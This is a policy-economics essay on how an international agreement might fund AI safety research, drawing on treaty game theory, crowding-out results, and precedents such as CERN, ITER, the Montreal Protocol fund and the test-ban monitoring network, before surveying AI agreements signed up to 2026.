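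Restraint in deployment means holding back a model until tests show it is safe enough. How much partial restraint achieves depends on the danger. If one release of a freely downloadable model could cause a catastrophe, restraint works like a weakest-link good, and a single defector ruins it. If the harm grows with the number of systems in use, as it might with fraud, every company that holds back reduces the total harm somewhat. Money cannot produce restraint directly, but it can pay for tests and inspections that show members whether others are complying.

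### The part of safety that sells

Developers already have commercial reasons to do some safety research. A bank won't buy a model that invents account balances, so a company that makes its models more reliable can expect to sell more of them. To that extent, safety research is a private good, which the market supplies, and a common fund might pay only for work that companies would have done anyway. Blomquist and colleagues give this objection some support by listing reliability among the kinds of safety work that also improve a system's performance.

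The usual reply is that companies first fund the safety research that helps sell their products. In vaccine development, Barrett observes that effective vaccines exist for diseases that also threaten rich countries, but companies had little reason to develop them for diseases found only in the poorest. In AI, someone who buys a coding assistant soon notices if the code doesn't run, but has little reason to pay extra for a test of whether the same model could help a stranger sabotage a water supply. A developer also earns nothing by telling its rivals how it fixed a fault.

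The reply is convincing about the direction of the bias but offers little evidence of its size. Lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity turn some of the harm to strangers into a cost for the developer, and companies sometimes publish research that has no obvious customer. Measuring the gap would require dividing developers' safety budgets according to who would suffer if the work stopped. The companies' own labels are not reliable enough for this. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe advances in capability as advances in safety.

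A common fund could apply the same division to grant applications. It could leave developers to stop their models from inventing legal citations, since law firms will pay for that. It could then fund the sabotage test, which mainly protects people who have never bought the model. Methods for reading a model's internal workings are harder to classify because they can help developers improve their products and help outsiders find hidden dangers. The fund might pay only for the parts of this work that developers have little reason to do themselves, such as publishing the methods and letting outsiders try them on the developers' models.

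## How can an agreement get its members to pay?

A fund for the safety research that developers neglect needs contributors, but every government would benefit from the published research whether or not it paid, and no world authority can force a state to join or stay. Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that international agreements must be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it in its own interest to join and keep its promises. A small example shows how much this condition can reduce what a fund collects.

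### Five members and a fund

Suppose five equal members can each pay for one unit of research or none. A unit costs €1 million and brings every member, including the one that pays, a benefit worth €0.4 million. The table shows the results in millions of euros.

| Members that pay | Net gain of each payer | Gain of each non-payer | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
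| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – | 5 |

A member that pays spends 1 and gets back 0.4, so paying leaves it 0.6 worse off whatever the others do. Without an agreement nobody pays, although each member would be 1 better off if they all did. This is the same prisoners' dilemma that makes mutual restraint difficult.

A treaty can solve part of the problem. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no third party enforces, and *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett, 2010) includes a version with the same structure as the five-member fund. Countries first choose whether to join. The members then decide together whether to pay, counting the benefits to all members, while each outsider decides for itself and pays nothing.

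Two members alone would not pay, because a unit costs 1 and brings them only 0.8 in total. Three would, because a unit brings them 1.2 in total and each nets 0.2. If one of the three left, the other two would stop paying and the leaver would lose its 0.2, so all three stay. A fourth member would net 0.6 inside the fund but gets 1.2 outside, so it doesn't join. The stable fund therefore has three payers and two free riders, and its total gain is 3, compared with 5 if all five paid.

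The number of payers is the cost of a unit divided by its benefit to one member, rounded up. Here 1 divided by 0.4 is 2.5, which gives three. The size of the group doesn't affect this number, so if 100 states faced the same costs and benefits, three would still pay, and the treaty would achieve about 3 per cent of the possible gain.

In Barrett's 2010 simulations, a treaty can attract fewer paying countries when the project costs less. The simulations concern machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, in a world of 100 countries. When a unit costs 79.5 times what it is worth to one country, 80 countries join, although each member barely recovers its cost, gaining only 5 while each outsider gains 800. When the cost falls to 19.5 times the benefit, only 20 countries join, because 20 are now enough to make the effort worthwhile. On these figures, the larger treaty achieves 80 per cent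 of what full co-operation on the machines would bring, and the smaller one 20 per cent. In Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), three countries are too many for full co-operation on some problems, while 200 are few enough on others.

The five-member fund survives because the remaining members would stop paying if one left. If two of them had promised to keep paying regardless, the third could leave and get 0.8 instead of 0.2. Funding that stops whenever a member leaves is awkward for a laboratory, which cannot dismiss its scientists each time and rehire them when the member returns.

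### Unequal members, side payments and repeated dealings

Unlike real states, the members in the example are equal, don't pay one another to join, and choose only once.

If one member gained more from a unit of research than the unit cost, it would pay without any treaty, as a great power might. Inequality can get some research funded this way, but the cost tends to fall on very few members. The economist James Andreoni showed that in a large group only the richest member contributes, according to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the theory of voluntary giving by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019).

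In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett concludes that side payments by themselves have virtually no effect on how much co-operation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. The three payers could, for example, offer the fourth member 0.2 each to join. With four units of research, each of the three would be left with 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the newcomer would get the 1.2 it had outside. But any of the three could then leave, let the remaining members carry on, and get 1.2 instead of 0.4. Side payments help more when members differ, for instance when a poor country would do the work if others covered its costs, but then the treaty has to keep the rich countries paying.

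Repeated dealings give members a way to punish one another. When all five countries are members, one that skips a year's payment saves 0.6 that year, net of the research it loses. If the others then close the fund for good, it loses 1 in each later year, so a patient government would pay. But that government may doubt the threat, because the other four would each gain 0.6 a year by keeping the fund open without it and nothing by closing it. In his 1994 article, Barrett also modeled repeated dealings, allowing only threats that members would not want to renegotiate afterwards, and again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

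In other repeated models, larger groups can co-operate. In an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, up to 67 countries could sustain full co-operation if they gave future benefits nearly the same weight as present ones. Barrett notes that under a slightly weaker test of credibility, every country can take part, but each must then do less for the agreement to remain self-enforcing. A treaty with many signatories may therefore collect only token sums. Barrett calls his own model implausibly simple and defends its pessimistic result by pointing to the climate negotiations up to 2010. Those negotiations offer some support, though they faced other obstacles besides free riding.

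### When a common fund replaces national spending

The discussion so far has assumed that members spent nothing on safety research before the fund existed. Some governments already pay for AI safety research, and they can cut that spending when they start contributing to a fund, an effect economists call crowding out.

Suppose three states each spend €10 million a year on safety research, and a new fund collects €4 million from each. If the states care only about the total amount of research and the money they have left for other purposes, they have no reason to want a different total, so each cuts its own programme to €6 million. The fund spends €12 million and the national programmes €18 million, so the total is still €30 million.

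In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) proved a general form of this result. Moving a small amount of wealth between people who all contribute to a public good doesn't change the total they provide. Larger transfers can change it, because some people stop or start contributing. Faias and colleagues explain that, by the same reasoning, taxes spent on a public good can displace voluntary gifts dollar for dollar.

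A state that was spending €3 million on safety research and has to pay €4 million into a fund can cut only €3 million of its own spending, and a state that was spending nothing has nothing to cut. Both states add new money, though those that already contribute to the fund may respond by reducing their own programmes somewhat. A fund therefore adds most when it brings in governments with little or no safety research of their own.

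Crowding out may also be incomplete because people value their own gift as well as the good it pays for, which Andreoni called a "warm glow", and so don't treat a tax as a perfect substitute for giving. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* found incomplete crowding out in the laboratory, and people who paid the tax were more co-operative than the theory predicted. Governments might have a similar reason to keep national programmes, since they want experts they can consult in confidence.

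The kind of research also matters. Chung's *Differentiated Public Goods* (2024) drops the assumption that all contributions buy the same thing, and in its model public money can attract private giving. For example, shared secure computers could make a national research team more productive, which could lead its government to enlarge it. Barbieri and Malueg study contributors who don't know one another's circumstances, and find that a public contribution can displace a smaller, equal or larger amount of private giving.

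Theory alone therefore doesn't settle how much national spending a common AI fund would displace. The danger is greatest when the fund does the same work as national programmes and one ministry pays for both, because its officials will see the overlap. An agreement could require members to keep their national spending at its earlier level. Officials could still meet that requirement by relabelling other computer science as "safety research", so members would need a common definition and someone to check the accounts.

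### Ways of collecting the money

An assessed scale fixes what each member owes, for example in proportion to national income. Members are then obliged to pay, and they don't have to argue over shares every year. ITIF, an American technology-policy institute, proposed something similar for clean energy, with countries committing to raise their research spending to an agreed share of GDP. Counting all national research also removes the temptation to cut one programme to pay for another. But countries can still refuse to join. In the five-member fund, the shares are already equal, yet a member of the full group gets 1.6 by leaving and only 1 by staying.

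Matching makes a contribution cheaper for the member that gives it. If the other four members together cover 0.8 of the cost of each unit, the buyer pays 0.2 and gets a benefit of 0.4, so it wants to buy. Faias and colleagues report Hal Varian's proof that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other. They also report a later result by Liu that small matching grants make everyone better off if everyone already contributes. If some contribute nothing, the grants may still help but aren't guaranteed to. A member that promises to match must also pay when another member contributes, and states that don't trust one another to pay an assessment have little more reason to trust that promise.

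A minimum participation clause, under which an agreement binds only once enough parties have joined, gives governments a reason not to stay out. If the five-member fund requires all five, a government that refuses gets nothing instead of the 1.6 it would get by free riding, while joining brings it 1. But the clause depends on the members' willingness to enforce it. If the fifth government refuses anyway, the other four would each gain 0.6 by deleting the clause and starting without it. A hesitant government that expects this will hold out. Once the fund is running, the clause doesn't stop a member from leaving unless the agreement also lapses when membership falls below the minimum.

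Members can set the condition in money instead. Each pledges a sum, and the pledges bind only if together they reach a target. Suppose a testing centre needs five units of funding and is useless with four. If the other members have pledged four, the last one can pay 1 for a benefit of 2, and it gains nothing by pledging less because the centre would not be funded. This suits a building or a large computer better than a research programme, which can nearly always start on a smaller scale. The members may also bargain over shares, since each would pay up to 2 rather than lose the centre. If everyone expects the others to pledge nothing, nobody has a reason to pledge.

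Pledges weaken if people expect someone to rescue the project. In laboratory experiments, Hall told participants that if their refundable pledges fell short, a government would provide the good and tax them for it. This made the voluntary effort less likely to succeed. Smaller states might similarly hold back from funding a joint AI laboratory if they thought a great power would build one anyway. They might hold back even more than Hall's participants did, because they wouldn't be taxed for it.

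Benefits reserved for members can make joining worthwhile. A payer in the five-member fund loses 0.6 on its contribution, so an extra benefit worth more than 0.6 would persuade it to pay regardless of what the others did. Members could reserve use of the laboratory's computers, or posts for their scientists, without withholding safety methods from outsiders. Keeping a method for detecting dangerous models to themselves would also give outsiders more reason to join, but the world would be less safe until they did.

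Members can also penalise outsiders, for instance by restricting trade with them. Barrett notes that joining then becomes a matter of co-ordination, since each country prefers to be inside the treaty if enough others are. The threat is weak while there are few members, because an outsider can trade with everyone else. Trade restrictions can also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Cutting a country off from advanced chips because it missed a research contribution would probably look excessive even to the members.

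Governments could charge AI developers a levy based on sales or computing power and pass it on to the fund, so that the money would not have to come from national budgets each year. The institute's clean-energy plan also relied on industry, through a modest carbon tax and higher fees for oil and gas drilling. A levy takes money from the companies whose products create the risk. It adds most to safety research when it falls on developers that do little of their own, because a developer that already publishes such research may cut it by the amount of the levy. Governments would still be tempted to free ride, because a country could attract developers by charging no levy, or collect one and keep the proceeds.

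### Treaties for breakthrough technologies

All these devices are meant for an agreement that has to keep its members paying year after year. A research treaty could avoid that need if it produced a technology so cheap and useful that everyone adopted it voluntarily. The economists who examined this idea were looking at climate change, where treaties that only limited emissions had disappointed them.

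*Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (Barrett, 2006) treats research on a technology separately from its use. In Barrett's model, countries need a certain amount of research before the technology exists at all, according to *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009). They may well fund it, as with pledges towards a target, because a country that gave less than its share would lose the whole benefit and one that gave more would waste the extra money.

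The problem arises when countries decide whether to adopt the technology. Suppose adoption costs a country 3 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country will adopt the technology on its own, though each would like the others to. This is the same free riding that prevented emission cuts, and it is why Barrett's answer was generally pessimistic. He made an exception for technologies that become more attractive as more countries use them.

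AI safety research can meet the same obstacle, since developers may skip a method that makes their models more expensive to run. In that case, even if the research treaty succeeded, the world would still need a rule requiring developers to use the result. A common format for safety tests is closer to Barrett's exception, because each additional user makes the results easier to compare.

In Hoel and de Zeeuw's version of Barrett's model, countries decide whether to join the treaty before they pay for any research, and further research makes the technology cheaper to adopt. A country will adopt the technology without a treaty once its own benefit covers the cost. This makes research more powerful than a limit on conduct, because the members no longer have to enforce adoption.

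The paper's numerical example has 20 countries, and each country that adopts gives every country a benefit of 1. The cost of adoption is 225 divided by total research spending, so spending 225 on research lowers the cost to 1. The table compares three outcomes.

| Outcome | Total research spending | Countries that adopt | Average net gain per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty, equal research contributions | 225 | 20 | 7.75 |
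| Stable treaty | 60 | 16 | 10 |
| Best outcome for all | 67 | 20 | 13.29 |

The countries do fairly well without a treaty here, provided each expects the others to pay for research. But they overspend, because they have to make the technology cheap enough for every country to adopt it alone. The 16 treaty members spend much less on research and accept an adoption cost of 3.75 each. Each gains 8.5, and the four free riders gain 16.

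The treaty holds because its members could do fairly well without one. If one member left, the remaining 15 would gain about 7.25 each by continuing but could gain 7.75 each without a treaty, so they would dissolve it. The leaver's gain would then fall from 8.5 to 7.75. If the 7.75 outcome were not available, the only stable treaty would have ten members, each gaining about 0.5. Hoel and de Zeeuw find that this outcome is unavailable when it takes too much research to make adoption individually worthwhile, and Barrett's pessimistic conclusion then applies. Even in the favourable case, without a treaty it could also happen that nobody pays for research because nobody expects the others to.

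This example illustrates the mechanism better than the amounts, because its countries are identical and know exactly what a given sum will achieve. In practice, nobody knows how much money it would take to make a reliable safety method cheap enough for every developer, and a government that doesn't know the threshold can easily convince itself that its contribution won't matter. The more hopeful conclusion applies to research with a clear path to lower costs, such as making an existing test faster to run.

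*Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, by Narita and Wagner, shows that when a technology brings greater benefits as more countries adopt it, full adoption can be self-enforcing, but countries also become less certain what the others will do. A government that expects few others to switch will keep its old technology, and if enough governments expect this, few will switch. A developer could hesitate over a common testing format for the same reason. Research funding would not persuade it to switch, but it might be persuaded if several large developers announced that they would switch on the same day.

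When adoption needs its own agreement, members must decide whether to put the research fund and the rules on conduct into one treaty. Barrett simulated treaties on emission cuts and carbon-removing machines, and the better choice varied. In four of the five simulations, every country preferred a combined treaty before it knew which treaties it would join. In the fifth, the combined treaty required so much of its members that the machines went unused, and the average country gained little more than 100, compared with about 269 from two separate treaties. For AI, the case for separate treaties is strongest when governments would readily pay for a laboratory but would reject a ban on releasing untested models.

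## What have earlier treaties funded jointly?

Since the 1950s, governments have paid into common laboratories, funds and monitoring networks, sometimes under agreements that also banned or limited something. The six arrangements described here range in cost to their members from a few million dollars a year to more than a billion.

### Two research projects

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money for pure research. Its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

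CERN's members pay in proportion to national income. For 2026 the 25 members owe a total of CHF 1,232 million. Germany owes CHF 252 million, or 20.4 per cent, and Estonia CHF 2 million, or 0.17 per cent. Each member has one vote in the Council, which adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority, so no government can block spending by itself as it could in Scharpf's joint-decision trap. The large payers have some protection in the Finance Committee. When the committee considered the annual report in June 2026, a recommendation needed the support of members that pay at least 51 per cent of the contributions, as well as a majority of those voting.

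Under CERN's convention, a member loses its vote if its arrears exceed two years' contributions, unless the Council accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. The convention also requires a country that joins late to pay something towards what the others have already built. Slovenia became a full member in June 2025 and owed a special contribution of CHF 4.1 million, 1.25 times its annual share, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). When the Council waived the 2025 payment of Ukraine, an associate member, the full members covered the missing CHF 1 million in proportion to their own shares.

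Outsiders can still read the results for free. CERN's four largest experiments submitted 253 papers in 2025. Members also get benefits that they share less widely, such as training and contracts. At the end of 2025, 3,677 doctoral students were working on experiments at CERN. The laboratory tracks whether each member's companies win a reasonable share of its orders. It aimed to cut the number of countries rated "very poorly balanced" for supplies from six to three by 2025, and got it down to two.

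ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can work as a source of energy. Its members are the European Union (through Euratom, its nuclear-energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) had the strictest possible minimum participation clause, since it could enter into force only when all seven members had ratified it. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and Europe can never withdraw because it is the host. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

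Europe pays 45.6 per cent of that cost and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, according to NucNet, a nuclear-industry news service. Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, mostly as finished components. This makes the project easier for governments to defend at home, because most of each member's money goes to its own factories and its engineers learn how to build part of a fusion reactor.

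Contributions in kind also make it hard to say what ITER costs. Members price their components in different ways and don't report those prices to the project, so ITER publishes no official estimate of its construction costs, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project*. Each member promised particular parts regardless of cost. Europe's commitment was initially estimated at about €2.7 billion, in 2008 prices. The European Court of Auditors' audit for 2024 reports that the European agency responsible now expects to spend €25.8 billion on its obligations, in 2024 prices. The increase is very large, though the ratio of the two figures exaggerates it because the later figure covers more and includes years of inflation.

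In 2024 ITER's managers also delayed the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. The auditors warned that Euratom might be unable to keep up with the higher payments. The ITER agreement came into force in 2007 for 35 years, and the members can extend it by ten years at most, to 2052, so all seven would have to ratify an amendment or a new treaty to run the project until 2059.

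Work on ITER has gone better under the new schedule. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that builders installed the sixth of the reactor core's nine sections in July 2026, almost six months early. ITER has yet to produce any fusion power, but China, Russia and the United States have all stayed in the project through the war in Ukraine. CERN, where Russia was never a full member, let its co-operation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024.

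Two cases can't establish that cash works and contributions in kind don't, particularly as ITER is the first machine of its type and CERN overspent on its own largest accelerator. But a joint AI laboratory that accepted chips, staff and access to models instead of money would, like ITER, depend on its members' deliveries. If a member was late, the laboratory's managers could not buy what was missing elsewhere.

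### Paying for other countries to comply

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply, but China and India still stayed out. They saw no reason to pay for more expensive substitutes when rich countries had caused most of the damage.

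In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new machines anyway, and machines for a safer coolant cost $3 million, the fund pays the $2 million difference. Industrialised countries contribute in proportion to their shares of the UN budget. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves projects, and a decision needs a majority in each group.

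The latest completed replenishment, for 2024 to 2026, was just under $1 billion, the largest until then, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The parties agreed on it in Nairobi in October 2023, EnviroNews Nigeria's *MOP35* reported. A significant part of the money goes towards replacing newer coolants that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate. The protocol's expert panel's lowest estimate for 2027 to 2029 was $1.2 billion, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The parties scheduled negotiations over the sum for November 2026.

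Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals the protocol controls, and a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 condition by around 2040. The fund's contribution is less clear. The best evidence that the money brought countries in is that China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after the parties agreed to pay. But joining also became more attractive at about the same time because the protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and chemical companies were developing substitutes.

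The fund also didn't prevent every breach. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country should have stopped producing by 2010, were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although China had received money from the fund to close its CFC plants. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. The payments gave the government a reason to comply, but scientists from other countries discovered through atmospheric measurements that some factories hadn't.

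For AI, the Montreal model best fits poorer countries, such as those that would need help investigating accidents or testing the models their hospitals use. It fits a limit on advanced training less well. The fund paid for changes at factories that could not easily afford them, while a limit on training would mainly restrain some of the world's richest companies, which governments could hardly ask taxpayers to compensate.

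### Paying to measure what others do

In the 1970s acid rain was killing fish in Scandinavian lakes, and much of the sulphur in it came from other countries. European governments, the United States and Canada signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, but it set no figures for cutting emissions. They could agree on measurement, and a protocol signed in Geneva in September 1984 provides long-term finance for EMEP, the programme that monitors how air pollution travels across Europe.

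Countries run and pay for their own measuring stations. The common budget pays for international centres that check the measurements and calculate how much of each country's pollution lands on the others. Parties in Europe have to contribute, now on the basis of the UN scale, and those outside the area EMEP covers may choose to. The budget is only a few million dollars a year because the centres are small and it doesn't cover the stations. During the Cold War, one centre was in Moscow and two were in Norway.

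The first binding restriction came in 1985, when some of the same countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain had accepted the financing protocol but refused to sign the 1985 agreement. In this case, paying for shared measurement was easier than accepting a limit, contrary to the usual account of European integration. The measurements were also useful for later limits. A second sulphur agreement in 1994 set different targets for each country, based on calculations of where its pollution fell and how much acid the soil and lakes there could bear.

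The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further by combining a complete ban on nuclear explosions with a worldwide monitoring network. The ban is not yet in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified the treaty, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

The network operates anyway, with about nine-tenths of its planned 321 stations and 16 laboratories complete. The stations detect ground vibrations, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles. A preparatory commission in Vienna collects the data and gives every signatory access. Signatories share the cost, roughly $130 million a year, based on the UN scale of assessments. The United States has paid the largest share for most of the network's history, although its Senate rejected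 the treaty in 1999. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, and its data also help warn of tsunamis.

The members have a well-funded network and a prohibition that most of them have accepted but that isn't legally in force, whereas Scharpf's account would lead one to expect a prohibition with a feeble budget. The case doesn't prove that paying is always easier than accepting a restriction, because most nuclear powers had already stopped testing voluntarily and were paying to monitor a restriction they observed in practice. Still, until the treaty enters into force, members can't demand an inspection of a suspected test site, even if they detect an explosion there.

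### Companies as payers

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. Laboratories in more than a hundred countries collect them and send some to centres that work with the World Health Organization (WHO), which recommends the strains for each season's vaccine. For decades countries shared samples without asking for anything in return. Then Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu because it feared foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford.

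After four years of negotiation, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It is not a treaty, but companies that receive potentially pandemic viruses from WHO's laboratory network sign contracts with WHO. Vaccine makers choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their output in a pandemic or selling it to WHO at an affordable price. Laboratories in the network are not supposed to seek patents on the shared material.

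Companies that make influenza vaccines, medicines or diagnostic tests and use the network also pay an annual contribution. Together they owe half of the network's running costs. WHO put those costs at $56.5 million for 2010, so the companies owe $28 million a year. Each company's share depends largely on its influenza sales. WHO uses most of the money to improve surveillance and preparedness, particularly in poorer countries, and keeps a reserve for responding to a pandemic.

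This comes close to the levy on AI developers described earlier, but the sum is tiny for an industry that sells hundreds of millions of vaccine doses a year. The promises of vaccine may be worth more, but they are less certain because the last influenza pandemic was in 2009, before the framework existed. In the next pandemic, a government might well stop a local factory from exporting doses until its own citizens had enough.

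### The six cases compared

| Arrangement | What members pool | Who pays | Recent size | Restriction beside the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | A laboratory | Members, by national income | CHF 1,232 million in 2026 | No military work at the laboratory |
| ITER | Reactor parts, staff and some cash | Europe 45.6 per cent, six others 9.1 per cent each | €25.8 billion for Europe's obligations over the whole project | Peaceful use of the technology |
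| Multilateral Fund | Money for poorer countries' compliance | Industrialised countries, on the UN scale | Just under $1 billion for 2024–2026 | Limits on ozone-destroying and some climate-warming chemicals |
| EMEP | Analysis of air pollution | European parties, on the UN scale | A few million dollars a year | Emission cuts in separate protocols |
| Test-ban network | Monitoring stations and data | Signatories, on the UN scale | About $130 million a year | Test ban, not in force |
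| Influenza framework | Virus samples and money for preparedness | Manufacturers, largely by sales | $28 million a year | Commitments to supply vaccine |

Most of these agreements use an assessed scale to divide costs, and three use the UN's. Only ITER's members negotiated their own split. Three arrangements combine a common budget with limits on what countries may emit, produce or test. Countries agreed to the Montreal restrictions before creating a fund, whereas in the acid-rain talks they agreed on joint funding before limits.

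### Was the good far from markets and weapons?

A popular explanation of CERN's success is that particle physics is useless for business and war, so no member worries about what another will do with the results. CERN's convention lets members withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security, but research on high-energy particles gives them little reason to.

ITER is harder to explain this way, because fusion power could be a very valuable product. Commercial value made the rules more complicated, but it didn't stop the members from building the reactor together. Members may delay publication long enough to protect an invention. They must license inventions made for the project to one another, free of charge, for publicly sponsored fusion research. No member has to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls. In June 2026 the members' council noted that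 the project was passing knowledge to private fusion companies, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

The test-ban network and the influenza framework contradict the explanation more directly. Nuclear testing is closely tied to military use, and flu vaccines are sold for profit. Yet members of both can share what they need to without revealing what they most want to protect. A seismic station records ground shaking without revealing how anyone's bomb works, and a vaccine maker can receive viruses through the influenza framework without showing rivals how it runs its factories.

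For AI, this suggests that safety work will be hard to share when it can't be separated from the model it concerns. A team that tests how well a model breaks into computer networks also learns which attacks succeed. Sharing will also be hard where safety research overlaps with capability research. It should be easier to pool accident reports, theoretical research and tests for dangers that no developer wants in its products.

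AI models can also be harder to monitor than nuclear tests or air pollution. Vibrations from a nuclear test and sulphur from a power station cross borders, so foreign scientists can measure them without the permission of the country responsible. A model that a company uses only on its own computers gives off no comparable signal, so a network monitoring such models would need the developers' co-operation, much as inspectors do.

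### Did payment buy something members could not get alone?

The rival explanation is that members paid because they got something they could not have obtained alone. This applies even to Germany, CERN's largest contributor, which pays about a fifth of the members' contributions and whose physicists can use the whole laboratory. A country can measure the acid in its own rain, but it needs its neighbours' data to find out where the acid came from. A vaccine maker could not collect viruses in a hundred countries by itself. Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer while others increased their production of CFCs.

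The test-ban network is the hardest case for this view, because the United States has its own worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions. The United States still benefits from the network's stations in places where it could not have built its own. The network would also make an American accusation of testing more credible, because other governments, which would have reason to doubt American officials, can examine the data themselves.

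This explanation fits all six cases, but perhaps too easily, because once a project has succeeded, one can nearly always name something its members could not have had alone. A stricter test is what a payer would lose by stopping. A CERN member would eventually lose its vote and risk its scientists' place in the laboratory. An industrialised country that stopped paying into the Multilateral Fund would lose nothing immediately. But the protocol links developing countries' ability to comply to the money, so a large donor that stopped paying would give those countries an excuse to go back to the old chemicals.

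In AI, the states with the most money have the least to gain from a general research laboratory. The United States and China already have researchers, computers and advanced models. Smaller countries would gain much more but can't pay as much. The leading states lack reliable information about one another's models, prompt news of accidents abroad and assurance that others will hold back when they do. A fund for those purposes would offer them something they could not buy at home. If they would pay for nothing else, the money would go to evaluation and monitoring, and alignment research would be left to each country.

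Under the influenza framework, public laboratories had the viruses, so countries could set conditions for the companies that needed them. This would be harder with AI because the companies have the models and public laboratories need access to them. Governments would first have to create something that developers want, such as a shared test result comparable to Europe's centralised drug licence.

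### The projects that failed

These six cases are famous partly because they lasted. A list of successes can't show how often joint funding works, and any feature the successes share can look like the reason they succeeded. Two failures show how misleading such a list can be.

In the 1960s several European countries and Australia formed the European Launcher Development Organisation to build a rocket. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. The members had the kind of incentive that is decisive under the second explanation, because they wanted their own launcher and most could not have afforded one alone. Yet none of the organisation's rockets put a satellite into orbit, and the members abandoned the programme in the early 1970s.

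The American government hoped that other countries would help pay for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas. Most of the money never came, even though the project was pure research with no obvious commercial or military use. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the United States had spent about $2 billion and estimates of the final cost had more than doubled.

Many other proposals never became treaties, so they are even easier to overlook. Estimating a joint AI laboratory's chances would require listing the projects that governments seriously considered and tracing what happened to each. The six successes and two failures were chosen because they are well known, so they show only that joint funding is possible, including on subjects as sensitive as nuclear testing.

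In the 1970s, many of the countries behind the earlier European rocket tried again through the new European Space Agency. This time France paid most of the cost and its space agency managed the whole project. The new rocket, Ariane, reached orbit on its first flight in 1979 and later launched commercial satellites for customers around the world. The technology's commercial value and the members' need for it had changed little since the first attempt, but one country was now in charge.

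## What do the AI agreements signed so far oblige their members to do?

The AI agreements signed so far impose very few legal obligations. Governments reached five international understandings on advanced AI between September and November 2026, and none legally requires them to pay for or restrict anything. By contrast, a CERN member that stops paying can lose its vote, and countries that ratified the Montreal Protocol had to stop making certain chemicals. The signatories of the AI understandings mostly promised to share information and work towards common tests. A government that breaks such a promise may be embarrassed, but no court or council can penalise it.

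A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but the understandings of 2026 are political declarations and summit announcements, except for one that the two sides never wrote down. The table adds two older agreements for comparison.

| Agreement | Legal force | Who signed or agreed | Who stayed out | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia | None |
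| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Treaty | The EU, Britain, the United States and others | China | A share of meeting costs |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | None | Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, India | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | None announced | United States and China | Open only to these two | None announced |
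| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | None | Ten states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and India | China and most of the group's own members | None in the text |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | None, and unwritten | Presidents Trump and Xi | Open only to these two | None |

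### The older agreements

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first international summit on AI safety, held in England. Its signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, but they didn't decide who would pay for it.

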